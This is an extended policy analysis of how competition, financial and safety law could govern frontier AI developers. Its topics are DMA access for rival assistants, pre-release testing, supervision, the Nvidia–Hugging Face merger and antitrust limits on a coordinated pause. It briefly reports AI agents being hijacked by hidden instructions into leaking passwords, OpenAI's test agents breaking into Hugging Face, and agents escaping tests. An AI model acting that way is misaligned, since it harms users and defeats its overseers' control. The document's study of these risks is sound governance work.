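| DMA | Designated for Search, Android, Chrome and other services | Not designated, since Claude fits no listed service clearly |
| Digital Services Act | Designated for Search, YouTube and other services | Not among the services named in August 2026 |
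| UK strategic market status | Designated for search and its mobile platform | Passes the turnover test, but would be hard to show as entrenched |
| DORA | Google Cloud designated | Not on the first list |
| UK critical third parties | Could qualify through its cloud | Could qualify if enough banks relied on Claude |
| Systemically important banks | Not a bank | Not a bank |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
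| US state frontier laws | Covered | Covered |

The competition and finance regimes cover Google mainly because of businesses it had before Gemini. Anthropic is worth far more than €75 billion, but these regimes do not cover it because designation also depends on what kind of service a firm runs and who relies on it. The two safety regimes cover both companies, regardless of who owns the chips. A supervisor worried about a dangerous model therefore does not first need to establish whether its developer is integrated.

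Google therefore answers to more supervisors, but none of them is responsible for its whole stack. The Commission's competition officials examine Android, financial supervisors examine Google Cloud, and the AI Office examines the model. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud depends on both companies, but under the first DORA list, financial authorities have direct powers only over Amazon.

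### Must a gatekeeper admit an agent it thinks unsafe?

The DMA is meant to promote fair competition, which sometimes requires giving rivals access that a cautious engineer would refuse. If a phone maker's own assistant can read messages and order food, the phone maker must give rival assistants equivalent access, free of charge. But a poorly secured assistant might obey an instruction hidden in an email and send the user's passwords to a stranger.

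Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues for access on competition grounds. It points out that most people carry only one phone, so an AI service that can't work properly on that phone can't reach the phone's owner. Bruegel prefers rules that apply in advance because an ordinary antitrust case can take a decade to produce a remedy.

Apple took the opposite position in June 2026, when it introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Commission's reading of the law would give any outside assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device. Apple had proposed that outside assistants reach the same features safely through an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission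 called this a request for an exemption. A Commission spokesperson said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching Siri AI and that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions", according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*.

Apple's security concern is reasonable, since Gray Swan's tests showed that some agents are very easy to hijack. But Apple considers the access safe enough for its own assistant, so the question is whether a rival's assistant is as well defended. Apple's plan would also have made rivals wait up to 18 months while Siri AI won over their customers.

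The Commission's 16 July decision on Google comes closer to an answer. It covers 11 Android features, such as waking an assistant by voice and letting it work in other apps. Google must open most of them by August 2027. For five of the most sensitive, including control of other apps and access to their stored data, Google may limit access to assistants that meet published privacy and security conditions. It can't add commercial conditions. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, and each assessment can take at most four weeks.

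So a gatekeeper must admit an outside agent that it distrusts, unless the agent fails a condition that applies to everyone. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, explains that Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. The Commission gave Apple less freedom in an earlier decision, which held that a gatekeeper can't restrict others merely because they are not the gatekeeper. That decision dealt largely with connected devices such as watches and headphones, and the analysis suggests that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier.

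The weakness is that Google will help judge its own competitors by vague standards. One condition requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission can't easily check decisions based on such terms. A measurable condition would help, such as a limit on how often hidden instructions succeed in a fixed set of attacks. If Gemini had to pass the same test, outsiders could see whether Google was excluding a rival for safety reasons or for profit.

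Similar conflicts will arise elsewhere. From January 2027 Google must share search data with rivals, including AI chatbots that offer search. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google may first assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks. Cloud companies would face a harder version of the problem if governments required them to serve rivals on equal terms, as Narechania and Sitaraman suggest. Separate ownership lets a supplier refuse a reckless developer, and a duty to serve would remove that safeguard unless the law made an exception for safety. Easier switching between clouds would let customers escape an outage, but it would also help a developer split a training run among several clouds to stay below a reporting threshold.

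### Testing before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a regime whose only purpose is safety. It is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified outsider for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report safety incidents promptly.

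The government could use this power only for the four dangers, and Amodei wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company has reason to ask for this protection, given the suspension of Fable 5 and the dispute with the Pentagon. A power with defined grounds and an independent test would be easier to challenge in court than the improvised measures officials have used so far.

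In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that it was noticeably weaker than the June essay. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

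The word "imminent" would probably cause the most trouble. A test can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it can't show that somebody is about to try, so a government with strong evidence of danger might still fail to get a judge's approval. Requiring that approval has merit after the Pentagon dispute, but the judge could apply a lower standard, or the law could let officials suspend a release for 30 days while they make their case. The other serious weakness is that evaluators would not need a license, so a developer could choose a lenient one, as drivers choose inspection garages that pass more cars.

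### Supervision like a bank's

Bank supervisors monitor a company continuously, unlike a release test, which covers a model at one moment. Supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks throughout the year, test how each bank would cope with a severe recession, and require a plan, often called a living will, for closing the bank without public money.

Some of the worst AI risks arise before release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was still testing the models, so a power to block their release would not have prevented the break-in. An examiner with access to OpenAI's alerts could have seen the warning two weeks earlier and asked why the tests were continuing. A developer that kept its best model for internal use would also avoid tests tied to release, but a supervisor of the whole company would still oversee it.

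In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of models. They suggested selecting developers by traits such as annual spending on AI research and development. The Treasury Committee has asked British financial regulators to run bank-style stress tests that simulate an AI-driven shock to the markets.

A supervisor that copied the banks' scoring system would have to count the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it. If owned compute were one of five equal categories, Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, would get 500 points from that category alone, almost four times the score that puts a bank on the list. Anthropic, which rents its compute, would score close to zero in that category.

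Requiring extra capital, as bank supervisors do, also suits AI firms poorly. A bank's capital absorbs losses, but money can't recall stolen model weights or undo a pandemic. Capital could pay victims of smaller accidents and keep a service running while customers moved elsewhere. For the gravest dangers, the useful part of bank supervision is the access it gives examiners.

### Would designation protect the largest firms?

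Complying with rules costs money, and large firms can afford it more easily than their competitors. Critics can fairly point out that a leading developer is promoting mandatory tests. The usual reply is that thresholds can spare smaller firms much of this cost. According to the Commission's review, the DMA imposes no compliance costs on firms that aren't gatekeepers, and developers with less than $500 million in revenue likewise avoid the heaviest state duties.

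A threshold can still discourage growth. If designation cost a developer $25 million a year, one that raised its revenue from $490 million to $510 million would end up worse off, even if all the new revenue were profit. Duties that increase in steps, like the banks' capital requirement, would weaken this disincentive.

Some firms have tried hard to escape designation, which suggests that it isn't always a privilege. The insurer MetLife sued and won after US regulators designated it as systemically important in 2014. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, sold most of its business and lost the label in 2016. An AI firm could likewise sell a division to get below a threshold, though this would reduce the danger only if the danger came from the firm's size.

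Investors may also read the label "systemically important" as a promise that the government won't let a firm fail. If they then charged half a percentage point less interest, a developer with $50 billion of debt would save $250 million a year, an advantage its smaller rivals wouldn't have. But governments can rescue a firm's customers without such a label. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all of its depositors, even though the bank wasn't on the global list of systemically important banks and a 2018 law had exempted most banks of its size from the strictest American rules. Investors expect a rescue because a failure would hurt many people, so leaving a firm off the list doesn't remove that expectation.

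Regulators can weaken the expectation of a bailout by designating a service and planning for its owner's failure. Designation under DORA gives the 19 suppliers no claim on public money. A living will for an AI developer could name who would keep the model running for hospitals and banks, and who would receive the weights if the company went bankrupt. Otherwise, its creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder.

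### Capture and gaps

Supervisors who depend on a company's experts may come to see risks as the company does. This happened at the FAA, the agency Amodei takes as his model. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. AI testing would be at least as vulnerable, because developers can pay far more than governments for people who understand the models. Rotating examiners, publishing test results and having the government assign each evaluator would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

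Supervisors can also fail to act on problems they have found. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. An examiner at an AI developer would need the authority to stop a test and a superior willing to support that decision.

Detailed rules leave officials less room for favouritism. But based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, Amodei expects that a rigid list of rules would probably lead companies to spend 95% of their compliance work on requirements that turn out to matter little. That is a reason to specify the dangers and the procedure in law and let supervisors update the tests.

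The largest gap is capable models that fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came close to the leading models of its time with about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations by Epoch AI's estimate, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate such a model by judgement, as it plans to do with AWS and Azure under the DMA, but only after somebody notices what the model can do. If the weights are already public by then, the Commission can add duties for the developer but can't recall the copies.

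Firm size is a sensible basis for supervision aimed at outages and market power, because both risks grow with the number of people who depend on a firm. It is a poor guide to the risk of hacking or biological weapons, where a laboratory with $100 million in revenue could do as much damage as one with $100 billion. For those dangers, a regulator would do better to run a short, cheap test of dangerous capabilities on every model above a low compute threshold, and to require full testing and supervision only for models that score high.

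## Should merger and partnership reviews take AI safety into account?

Designation adds duties to firms that are already large, whereas merger review lets a competition authority demand the companies' internal documents and stop a purchase before it happens. Authorities use these powers to protect competition. Using them to protect people from unsafe AI would be harder, since few of the dangers show up in prices or market shares.

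### What a review asks

A horizontal merger joins two rivals, and the main worry is the loss of competition between them. A vertical merger joins firms at different layers, such as a cloud company and a model developer. The number of rivals in each layer stays the same, so officials look at how the merged firm might treat the companies that depend on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), published as a draft in April, identify foreclosure as the main danger. A merged firm forecloses its rivals when it cuts them off from something they need, or supplies it on worse terms. The Commission has to show that the firm could do this, that it would gain by doing so, and that competition would suffer.

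To foreclose rivals, a firm needs market power in at least one of the layers and a technical way to use it. It could refuse to sell to them or make its product work less well with theirs. Under the draft, giving an improvement only to its own division also counts as foreclosure if rivals could have expected the same improvement without the merger.

Whether the firm would gain is partly arithmetic. Suppose a cloud company buys a model developer, and a rival developer uses the same cloud to serve 1,000 customers. The cloud company earns $10 a month on each of them, so throwing the rival out costs it $10,000. If 60% of the rival's customers then leave, half of those switch to the cloud company's own model, and each is worth $40, it gains:

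1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $40 = $12,000

Foreclosure is profitable in this case. If only 40% of the departing customers switched to the firm's model, the firm would gain just $9,600 from them and lose money overall. It could still profit by charging the rival more, because it would keep some of the rival's business and win some of the rival's customers. The draft also recognises that a firm may accept a loss now to keep a rival too small to threaten it later.

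A separate concern is that a cloud company can learn about a rival's secret plans from the rival's orders, as Anthropic has warned its investors. This also matters for safety, because a developer that distrusts its supplier has a reason to tell it less about faults and break-ins.

### Partnerships that escape review

Most of the large deals between cloud companies and AI developers are partnerships, not acquisitions. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three of them: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff reported that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue and, in varying degrees, consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive to switch clouds, limit other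 developers' access to computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

Merger law usually applies only when one company gains some control over another. In Britain the lowest level is "material influence" over a company's policy, and a later increase to actual control counts as a new merger. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it believed Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not gained control since. It said this didn't mean the partnership was harmless. In late 2024 it had also declined to review Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon. The Google partnership didn't amount to material influence, and in Amazon's case Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small.

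Since then the ties have changed without becoming mergers. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, while their exclusive supply arrangement lapsed. Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%. An authority that acts only when an investor gains control may wait indefinitely, while contracts and loans give investors much of the same influence.

Some large companies hire a start-up's leaders, and often license its technology, instead of buying the company. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the two US antitrust agencies about these "reverse acqui-hires", pointing to deals such as Google's $2.4 billion hiring from the coding start-up Windsurf. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip firm Groq and hire its top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal that way to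 avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

The control test also does not address Heim and colleagues' concern that a cloud company might cover for a developer it profits from. A competition authority could correctly find no merger even though the developer's main outside check is one of its investors.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, announced in September 2026, is an ordinary purchase, so nobody disputes that it is a merger. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that most AI runs on. Hugging Face is the main place where developers publish open-weight models, and it hosts more than 3 million of them, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, and Estrada (2026) infers from this that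 Nvidia is paying mostly for Hugging Face's position in open-source AI.

Stan relays a Reuters report that the Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The questions accompany a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, that would be useful evidence of what it might do with Hugging Face.

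Rivals often supply the best evidence in merger reviews, but in Nvidia's planned acquisition of Hugging Face they have mixed motives. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm compete with Nvidia, but all three also invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), so they will receive part of the price if the deal goes through.

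#### The European threshold

American law requires companies to report deals above a certain value, and Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face is far above it. The EU's thresholds are based on sales. Normally at least two of the companies must each sell more than €250 million a year within the EU. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, converts the price to about €11.13 billion, and at that exchange rate Hugging Face's revenue is about €129 million. Even if all of it came from the EU, it would be only about half the threshold. A second test has lower limits but still requires two companies to each have €100 million in EU sales, so more than three-quarters of Hugging Face's revenue would have to come from the EU.

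A national authority can refer a smaller deal to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU's merger law. In 2024 Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission took the case and approved the deal without conditions that December, but Nvidia is still challenging the use of Article 22 in court. According to the summary of its claim on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Nvidia relies on a September 2024 ruling about the biotechnology company Illumina, in which the EU's highest court held that a country can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Italy can call in some small deals, so the dispute is about whether that kind of power is enough.

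The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, heard the case in March 2026, and its judgment is due on 16 December. The approval of Run:ai will stand either way, but Foo reports that a win for Nvidia could further limit the Commission's power over small deals. Even then, the Hugging Face deal might still be reviewed. Germany can examine any purchase worth more than €400 million if the company being bought has substantial operations there, whatever its revenue. If Hugging Face meets that condition, Germany could review the deal itself or refer it to the Commission without using a call-in power.

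Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate. The organisations fear that Europe could use open models to escape dependence on a few developers and end up dependent on Nvidia's chips.

#### What the neutrality pledge covers

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, and that developers will be free to choose their cloud and their chips. The Commission's draft gives promises of this kind little weight. Even a signed contract counts only if it:

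- clearly covers every practical way of disadvantaging rivals,
- lets the other side see a breach,
- lets a court verify the breach, and
- lets the court put things right quickly enough to matter.

Nvidia's pledge falls well short because it is a blog post that no rival can enforce. It also doesn't cover the order of search results or how soon Hugging Face's software libraries support a new chip. If the libraries supported each new Nvidia chip at launch and each new AMD chip two months later, Nvidia would not have broken the pledge, because developers could still choose AMD.

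Nvidia would also have little to lose. If steering developers towards its chips sold an extra $500 million worth of them at a 70% margin, it would gain $350 million, more than twice Hugging Face's annual revenue. The best argument for Nvidia is that developers could leave, since anyone can copy open weights to another site and Alibaba already runs a rival one called ModelScope. If Hugging Face lost its users, it would be worth nothing to Nvidia as a distribution point. But favouring Nvidia slightly might never annoy enough users to make them move, and the draft warns that a restriction aimed at a few firms is harder to detect.

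### Who would police the models?

None of the reported questions is about dangerous models. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, which protects the people who download them, but the scan can't detect whether a model would help someone hack a hospital. Its staff can remove a model or limit access to it. In 2022 they disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, but only after people had begun to download it.

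The law requires little more of a host. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company must act on illegal content once someone reports it, but a model that is very good at hacking may be legal. The AI Act's duties fall on the model's developer. If the developer is anonymous, or has only stripped the safeguards from somebody else's model, the host may be the only company a regulator can find.

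Testing all 3 million models on Hugging Face for dangerous skills would be impractical. At an illustrative $1,000 per test, it would cost $3 billion, or 20 years of the company's revenue. Testing only the 1,000 most capable or most popular new models each year would cost $1 million. Hugging Face could afford that now, and Nvidia could pay for far more thorough tests. Huang says Nvidia can help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models.

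The same owner would have reasons to test less strictly. Nvidia is the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, so it would be judging its own work alongside its competitors'. One of its newest models did very badly on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run popular models, and removing a popular model could reduce those sales. An independent Hugging Face has a milder version of this conflict, since it wants everyone to publish there.

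Owning the chips as well would not give Nvidia a way to switch off a dangerous model. In principle, a chip could check each model against a list of banned ones, but changing a single weight would defeat an exact match. Downloaded copies would keep running, and Nvidia would not learn much more about how people use those copies, because most run in data centres it doesn't own.

Joint ownership would, however, give governments more influence over what Hugging Face hosts. Nvidia needs US licences to sell advanced chips to China, so an official who wanted Hugging Face to delete Chinese models could threaten a business worth billions. That threat would help if the models were dangerous and Hugging Face had refused to act, but it would work just as well if the official only wanted to protect American developers from cheaper competition. A legal procedure for ordering removals, with published reasons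 and an appeal, would let governments get dangerous models removed without relying on private pressure.

### Safety as a kind of quality

The simplest way to bring safety into a review is to treat it as part of product quality, which would require no new law. Authorities already object to mergers that would make products worse, and the Commission's draft lists privacy and resilience among the things on which companies compete. Suppose two companies sell software that turns doctors' dictation into notes, and hospitals choose between them by comparing error rates. If the companies merged, neither would lose customers to the other by making more mistakes, so the authority could object even if prices stayed the same.

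Reviews of vertical deals can take safety into account too. For example, if a model developer owned Hugging Face and found security flaws in every model, but warned only the users of its own models, it would make its rivals' products less safe.

Treating safety as a form of quality depends on customers caring about it, because under the draft, a quality counts only to the extent that it matters to competition in that market. Hospitals compare error rates, but few buyers choose a model because it would refuse to help a stranger build a weapon. The approach therefore covers ordinary reliability reasonably well and catastrophic misuse hardly at all. Officials would also need technical help, since the strength of safeguards is harder to compare than error rates.

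### Safety as a benefit of the deal

The companies can also use safety to defend a merger. Under the draft, they have to explain how the deal would produce the benefit, which must be verifiable, depend on the merger and reach consumers. Nvidia would have to state how many models it would test and to what standard, and explain why it couldn't pay an independent Hugging Face to do the testing.

Such claims are economically plausible, since a single owner may pay for safety fixes that separate firms wouldn't. The draft guidelines welcome mergers that make the companies more able and willing to invest in the security of critical infrastructure. B.T. reports in *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026) that the final guidelines give more weight to long-term gains from innovation, investment and resilience. They appeared on 7 December and apply to deals that companies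 notify after 1 January 2027.

Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advises merging companies, reports in *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) that the European Commission has never cleared a deal because its benefits outweighed the harm. This question arises only in the few cases where the Commission finds harm. Over 99% of its merger decisions in ten years were approvals, according to its *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has said that the Commission won't approve deals on the basis of companies' "wishful thinking", according to The Capitol Forum's *Ribera* (2026).

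The requirement to benefit consumers can also leave out safety gains that go to other people. If a merger cost customers €10 million a year in higher prices and prevented €30 million of hacking damage to people who had never bought the product, society would gain €20 million. Reviewers who counted only the effect on customers would find a €10 million loss. American courts are likewise reluctant to accept social benefits as a justification for restraining competition. Counting benefits to people who aren't customers would fix this, but it would also let companies offer vague public benefits in exchange for market power.

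The merged company could also use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. Suppose it required every model on Hugging Face to pass its own safety test, at $200,000 per model. Nvidia could absorb the cost, but a university group couldn't, and the site would lose some of Nvidia's competitors along with some dangerous models. An honest owner might adopt the same rule, so reviewers couldn't infer the motive from the rule alone. As with Google's conditions for outside assistants on Android, it would help if the owner's products had to pass the same test. An independent body could run the test and charge according to the developer's size.

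### Safety as a condition of approval

An authority can approve a deal on conditions. When Google bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, it promised the European Commission that for ten years it wouldn't use Europeans' health data for advertising, and an independent trustee monitored compliance. The Commission was concerned about competition in advertising, but the condition also protected privacy.

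Similar conditions would suit Hugging Face. Nvidia's power to remove or demote a model could harm both competition and safety, so one set of rules could address both. The authority could require published grounds for removal, the same tests for Nvidia's models as for others, and a right of appeal to someone outside the company. A trustee with access to the records could check whether search results favoured Nvidia and whether staff had ignored warnings about a popular model.

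Conditions on a deal bind only the buyer, usually for a limited time, and leave ModelScope and every other host unaffected. A company that built its own hosting site instead of buying one would face no conditions. Competition authorities are also supposed to fix the competition problem that a deal creates, so a condition about biological weapons could be challenged in court.

Wider powers create a risk of a different kind of abuse. The US Federal Communications Commission judges transfers of broadcast licences by the public interest, a much looser test than harm to competition. In July 2025 it approved the sale of Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias in CBS's news coverage. An official with equally loose powers over AI mergers could ask for better protection against cyberattacks, but could also ask for a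 chatbot more favourable to the government.

### A separate decision on safety

Separate agencies could review competition and AI safety, much as they review competition and financial stability in banking. When large American banks merge, the Justice Department considers competition, and the Federal Reserve has to consider whether the combined bank would endanger the financial system. Either can object. So competition officials don't need to be experts on bank failures, and banks can't win approval for a monopoly by promising to be prudent.

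Parts of such a system exist for AI. To protect public security, EU countries can block a merger that the Commission has approved, if the measure is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. For many AI companies, whatever their revenue, Britain requires buyers to notify the government before taking a stake of more than 25%, so that it can check for threats to national security. A 12% stake like Amazon's in Anthropic wouldn't trigger that duty.

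No safety agency reviews AI mergers the way the Federal Reserve reviews bank mergers. Creating one would add delay and a second agency for companies to lobby. It would also help only when a company makes an acquisition, and most of the dangerous decisions at AI companies have nothing to do with mergers. For hosting, a general law would do more. It could require every large host, whoever owns it, to test the most capable models it distributes and to act on credible warnings.

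Such a law would also make the competition review easier. The Commission's draft allows officials to consider other regulation that reduces a firm's incentive to foreclose rivals, if that regulation is lasting, binding and likely to catch violations. If Hugging Face's owner had to apply the same public safety rules to all models, it would have less room to invent its own rules. Until such a law exists, conditions on the Nvidia deal are the best substitute, because only Nvidia's purchase gives the authorities a reason to ask for them.

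### Would blocking deals speed up the race?

If more rivals make AI development more dangerous, blocking mergers could increase a risk that competition officials ignore. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 22 percentage points higher with three leading labs than with two, so blocking a merger between two of the three would leave the risk that much higher than allowing it.

This is a poor basis for approving a merger. The figure is illustrative, and the merged lab would have more chips and money than either lab had alone. If that made it faster, as the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests, some of the benefit of having fewer labs would disappear. The surviving labs would also be harder to replace if one of them behaved badly, and harder for a government to confront.

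Most of the deals discussed here are vertical, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Blocking Nvidia's purchase wouldn't change the number of frontier developers. Blocking partnerships could even reduce it. Anthropic has funded much of its growth with money from Amazon and Google, and it might have had to sell itself to one of them if the authorities had forbidden minority stakes.

By Gan's own figures, a common speed limit would reduce the risk much more than mergers would. It would also leave the labs as separate companies that can check and replace one another. But the labs would have to agree on the limit, or a government would have to impose it.

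## Can rival developers lawfully cooperate on safety or slow down together?

If a shared limit on the pace of development would reduce the danger more than mergers would, the simplest way to get one might be for the leading developers to agree on it. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. American law lets rivals cooperate on safety in many ways, such as exchanging accident reports, but an agreed pause could put them in court for years, even if they all acted in good faith.

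### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

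In a per se case, the plaintiff has to prove little more than that the agreement existed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff also has to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market, and most plaintiffs fail.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition endangers the public, which is the one AI developers would most like to use. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to worse and more dangerous engineering work. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the court's description of this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant can't argue that it is bad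 for a particular industry.

Safety can still matter under the rule of reason if it makes competition work better. For example, a common test could let hospitals compare models' error rates, so developers would compete harder on accuracy. But developers can't defend an agreement by arguing that less competition makes the public safer, which is the main argument for a pause. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product, but companies couldn't safely rely on that.

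### From incident reports to an agreed pause

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk. If one developer tells the others how its agents escaped from a test, they can repair the same flaw, and nobody sells less. As precedents, airlines exchange safety information, and in 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the 2015 law might already cover some AI safety research but recommends an explicit exemption. The main danger is that a report could also reveal the developer's training methods or release dates to its rivals. Publishing the report avoids most of this problem because customers and smaller competitors can read it too.

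Joint testing is legally riskier because it can reveal more. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit. Testing unreleased models would find dangers earlier, but it would also show each company how its progress compared with its rival's, and a company that knew it was well ahead might compete less. An independent tester could reduce this risk by giving each developer only its own model's results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, but it does not cover agreements that restrict output.

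Common standards are usually lawful, though companies have often used them against competitors. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused them immunity from the resulting antitrust claim. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, makes a similar accusation against the leading AI companies, calling their proposals for joint rules "a cartel by another name".

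Companies can also cooperate to keep safety low. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting the charge. A shared standard is less likely to hold safety back if any developer can go beyond it.

An agreed pause carries the most legal risk of the four. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The risk depends on who makes the commitment.

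| Design | What developers commit to | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Nothing; each may pause under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contracts with a shared auditor | Each lets the auditor test its models and trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one firm's failure still stops the others |
| Agreement between developers | To stop, notify one another and accept checks | High; a court could find it illegal per se |
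| Statute | Nothing to each other; the law orders them to stop | Low, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

A pause needs clear commitments, notification and checks to work, but these also make the agreement easy to prove. Suppose 10 million customers pay $20 a month, and a court in an antitrust case finds that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10% less. Their loss would be $120 million, which antitrust law triples to $360 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

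### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it is more flexible than the American per se rule. Even a serious restriction can be exempted if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The last condition would be hard to meet if every frontier developer joined a pause.

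Joint research has its own exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the regulation's reasoning that such cooperation usually promotes progress when the partners have complementary skills. For competitors, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and it doesn't cover limits on output.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models make some agreements between developers unnecessary. An American antitrust exemption would not protect developers in Europe.

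### From a petition to a lawsuit

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed in late July and said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). A copy of the signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and that Anthropic endorsed the petition. One signatory, Schulman, would prefer developers to design the coordination themselves before the government steps in, according to The Decoder, but antitrust law makes this riskier than involving the government first.

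In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI developers antitrust protection for some safety cooperation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

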